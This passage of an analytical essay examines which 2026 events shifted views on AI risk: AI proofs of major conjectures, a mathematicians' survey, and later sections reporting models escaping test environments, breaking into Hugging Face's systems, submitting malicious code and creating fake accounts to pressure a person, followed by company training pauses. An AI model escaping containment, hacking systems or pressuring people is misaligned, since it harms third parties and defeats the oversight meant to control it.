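AI's most impressive achievements since then have been in mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a given number of points can be exactly one unit apart. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The problem is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. The solution shows that an initially smooth flow can break down in a finite time if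 a smooth outside force acts on it.

In November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude for about six weeks and proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that a month earlier the mathematician Terence Tao had estimated that people and AI would prove it together in about 2050. The proof has about 17 million lines of computer code. A proof checker has verified it, but people have not yet had time to understand it.

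Recorded reactions to a result that came about 24 years early are mixed, which suggests that surprise isn't what makes people afraid of AI.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says AI's progress in mathematics shortened his timeline. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He was struck by how quickly models went from being unable to reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 to reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In 2026, one solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours.

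One objection is that proving theorems is a narrow skill. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI research needs those abilities much less. Mathematicians want to understand things, so a long list of settled conjectures has limited value to them. An AI company mainly wants to know which changes make a model learn faster or perform better, and a system that works nonstop combining known ideas could find many such changes.

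The question is again whether a skill transfers, as it was with TD-Gammon and AlphaGo. Patel's comparison has to account for at least one difference between mathematics and AI research. A computer can check a proof with certainty and with little computing power, but testing an idea about training may take a great deal of it, and what works in a small model can fail in a large one. Patel also cites more direct evidence from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which spent three months inside Anthropic. It concluded that the company was making progress on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI probably accounted for most of the gain.

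Patel is not an AI researcher, and his argument is about when powerful AI will arrive. Like AlphaGo's victory, it could change someone's view of the timing without making them think such AI is more likely to escape control.

### What worried the mathematicians

The results affected mathematicians more personally. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in September and early October. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Many of the written answers are about funding, hiring, and the fear that AI will solve a problem while a student is still working on it. More than 60% of those who used a paid AI subscription paid for it themselves, and some said they felt they had to use AI to keep up.

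A few respondents thought this was the wrong thing to worry about. One said they felt like a dinosaur wondering whether the shadow of the incoming meteor would spoil a trip to the beach. Another was considering a move into AI safety. By contrast, one found AI "deeply incompetent at original research".

Brandenberger and colleagues warn that the survey isn't rigorous, since it spread through email lists and word of mouth. Like the Go professionals in 2016, the respondents are experts in an activity that AI has taken up, and most of them don't build AI. Their answers therefore show who felt a loss, not how AI researchers judge the risk. Established mathematicians had similar concerns. In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) imagined, but did not predict, a future in which AI is far better than people at mathematics and yet mathematical progress stalls.

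The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had criticised Watson's advantage on the buzzer, went further. Within days of the Navier–Stokes announcement, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge of our lifetimes and that he himself had been wrong. He recalled that twenty years earlier, sceptical computer scientists would ask to be woken up when AI agents broke out of containment and solved the great open problems of mathematics. Both had now happened, and he thought it dishonest to pick a new test.

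Aaronson's case is strong because he remembers a condition that people had stated before the event. But he had already worked on AI safety at OpenAI for two years, starting in 2022, so he already had some worries when 2026 began. He also cites both the escapes and the mathematics, and we can't tell whether either would have moved him on its own. He now describes AlphaGo as one of the "first rumblings", a description he could give only in hindsight, ten years later.

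### When models got out

Accidents fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event better than achievements do, because nobody plans them and the harm, or the sign of harm to come, is easier to see.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two models it was testing had left their test environment, reached the internet and broken into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In the same month, during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person in charge of it. The institute reported that no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model attacked just as often. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

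On September 20, a research model that OpenAI was training gained limited internet access. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the model was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service.

Krauthammer needed five steps to get from a chess move to a machine with a will of its own. It is a much shorter step from a model that leaves its test environment to one that escapes human control, though people can still play down such an incident. The British test ran with internet access on and some of the model's safeguards off. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not have finished their safety training, unlike the ones customers use. These are fair points about the danger of released products, but they are less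 reassuring about research models, which are usually the most capable.

The incidents fit less well with Birkland's condition that policymakers and the public learn of an event at virtually the same time. The British institute is part of the government and knew about its own incident before the public did, and OpenAI had time to prepare an account of each of its incidents before disclosing it.

### What companies did next

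After Deep Blue's win, researchers held a workshop about chess. After AlphaGo's, they gave interviews, and South Korea's government decided to spend more on AI. No laboratory is known to have stopped working on its models because of any of the four victories.

OpenAI did stop twice. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that on August 18 the company paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes that decision to an accident (the Hugging Face incident) and to early evidence that a forthcoming model might be extremely capable at cyberattacks.

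The second pause has a simpler explanation. After the September 20 incident, OpenAI ended the training run involved, then suspended all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until October 1. It said that its safety case, the evidence-based argument that the training was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that laboratories should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any such training. By the time OpenAI announced in October that training had resumed, it had barred internet access for its most advanced training runs, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

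In this case, an organisation of AI researchers acted within days, at considerable cost, and named the event as its reason. None of the four victories comes close on the second and third tests. Part of the difference is that an accident gives people something definite to do. As with Dolly, there was a specific activity to stop and a specific gap to close.

The remedy was also narrow. A company can repair its network without anyone changing their mind about superintelligence, and it has legal and commercial reasons to prevent its models from breaking into other people's systems. No survey shows whether the accidents made researchers at OpenAI or elsewhere more worried about losing control of AI.

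### What the employees' letter cited

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing the automation of AI research. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of Anthropic. The signatories wanted the option to slow down but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

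The statement's signatories argue from a forecast and cite no achievement or accident. They say that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. The 2015 priorities paper did not rest on any breakthrough either.

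Some signatories gave more specific reasons in personal comments. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI mentioned "frontier math breakthroughs" and software engineering. Dawn Song of Meta cited tests in which AI agents found and exploited real software vulnerabilities. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years evaluating AI capabilities at Google, wrote that "the recent pace of progress has been a shock". Julian Schrittwieser, who helped create AlphaGo, also signed, but his signature ten years later doesn't show that AlphaGo worried him.

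The accident may still have helped. ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) notes that the letter appeared the week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The day the letter was published, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt. But the organisers may have begun collecting signatures before the disclosure, and the incident may only have made it easier for people to sign. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, so their employees could sign without defying them.

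### Too many causes at once

The events of 2026 came so close together that each falls well within the two-year window of all the others.

| 2026 | Mathematical results | Accidents | Warnings and restraint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May | Erdős's unit distance conjecture | | |
| July | | Hugging Face incident disclosed, misconduct in the British test | Employees' letter |
| August | Ten results in mathematics and computer science | | OpenAI's first pause |
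| September | Navier–Stokes | Research model reaches the internet | OpenAI's second pause begins |
| October | More than 700 further results from OpenAI | | OpenAI announces tighter containment |
| November | Riemann hypothesis | | Patel's shorter timeline |

There were other pressures too. In September OpenAI decided not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it fell short on safety, as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports. That month the researcher Jacob Coxon also resigned from Anthropic and warned of human extinction, which the Center for AI Safety's newsletter credits with a surge in public attention. Long-standing campaigners also became more urgent. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, who has worked on AI safety for many years, sees a 50% chance of disaster if companies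 press ahead as fast as they can, and wants a pause in improving the most advanced AI.

The employees' letter came before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results, so neither can have prompted it, although the Erdős result could have contributed. OpenAI attributed its September pause to a specific accident. Aaronson wrote before that accident, so he must have had earlier escapes in mind.

But achievements and accidents can have a common cause. A model that can keep working on a hard problem for days is better at both mathematics and finding ways around restrictions. Researchers who became more afraid in 2026 may have been responding to that persistence, whichever example they mentioned.
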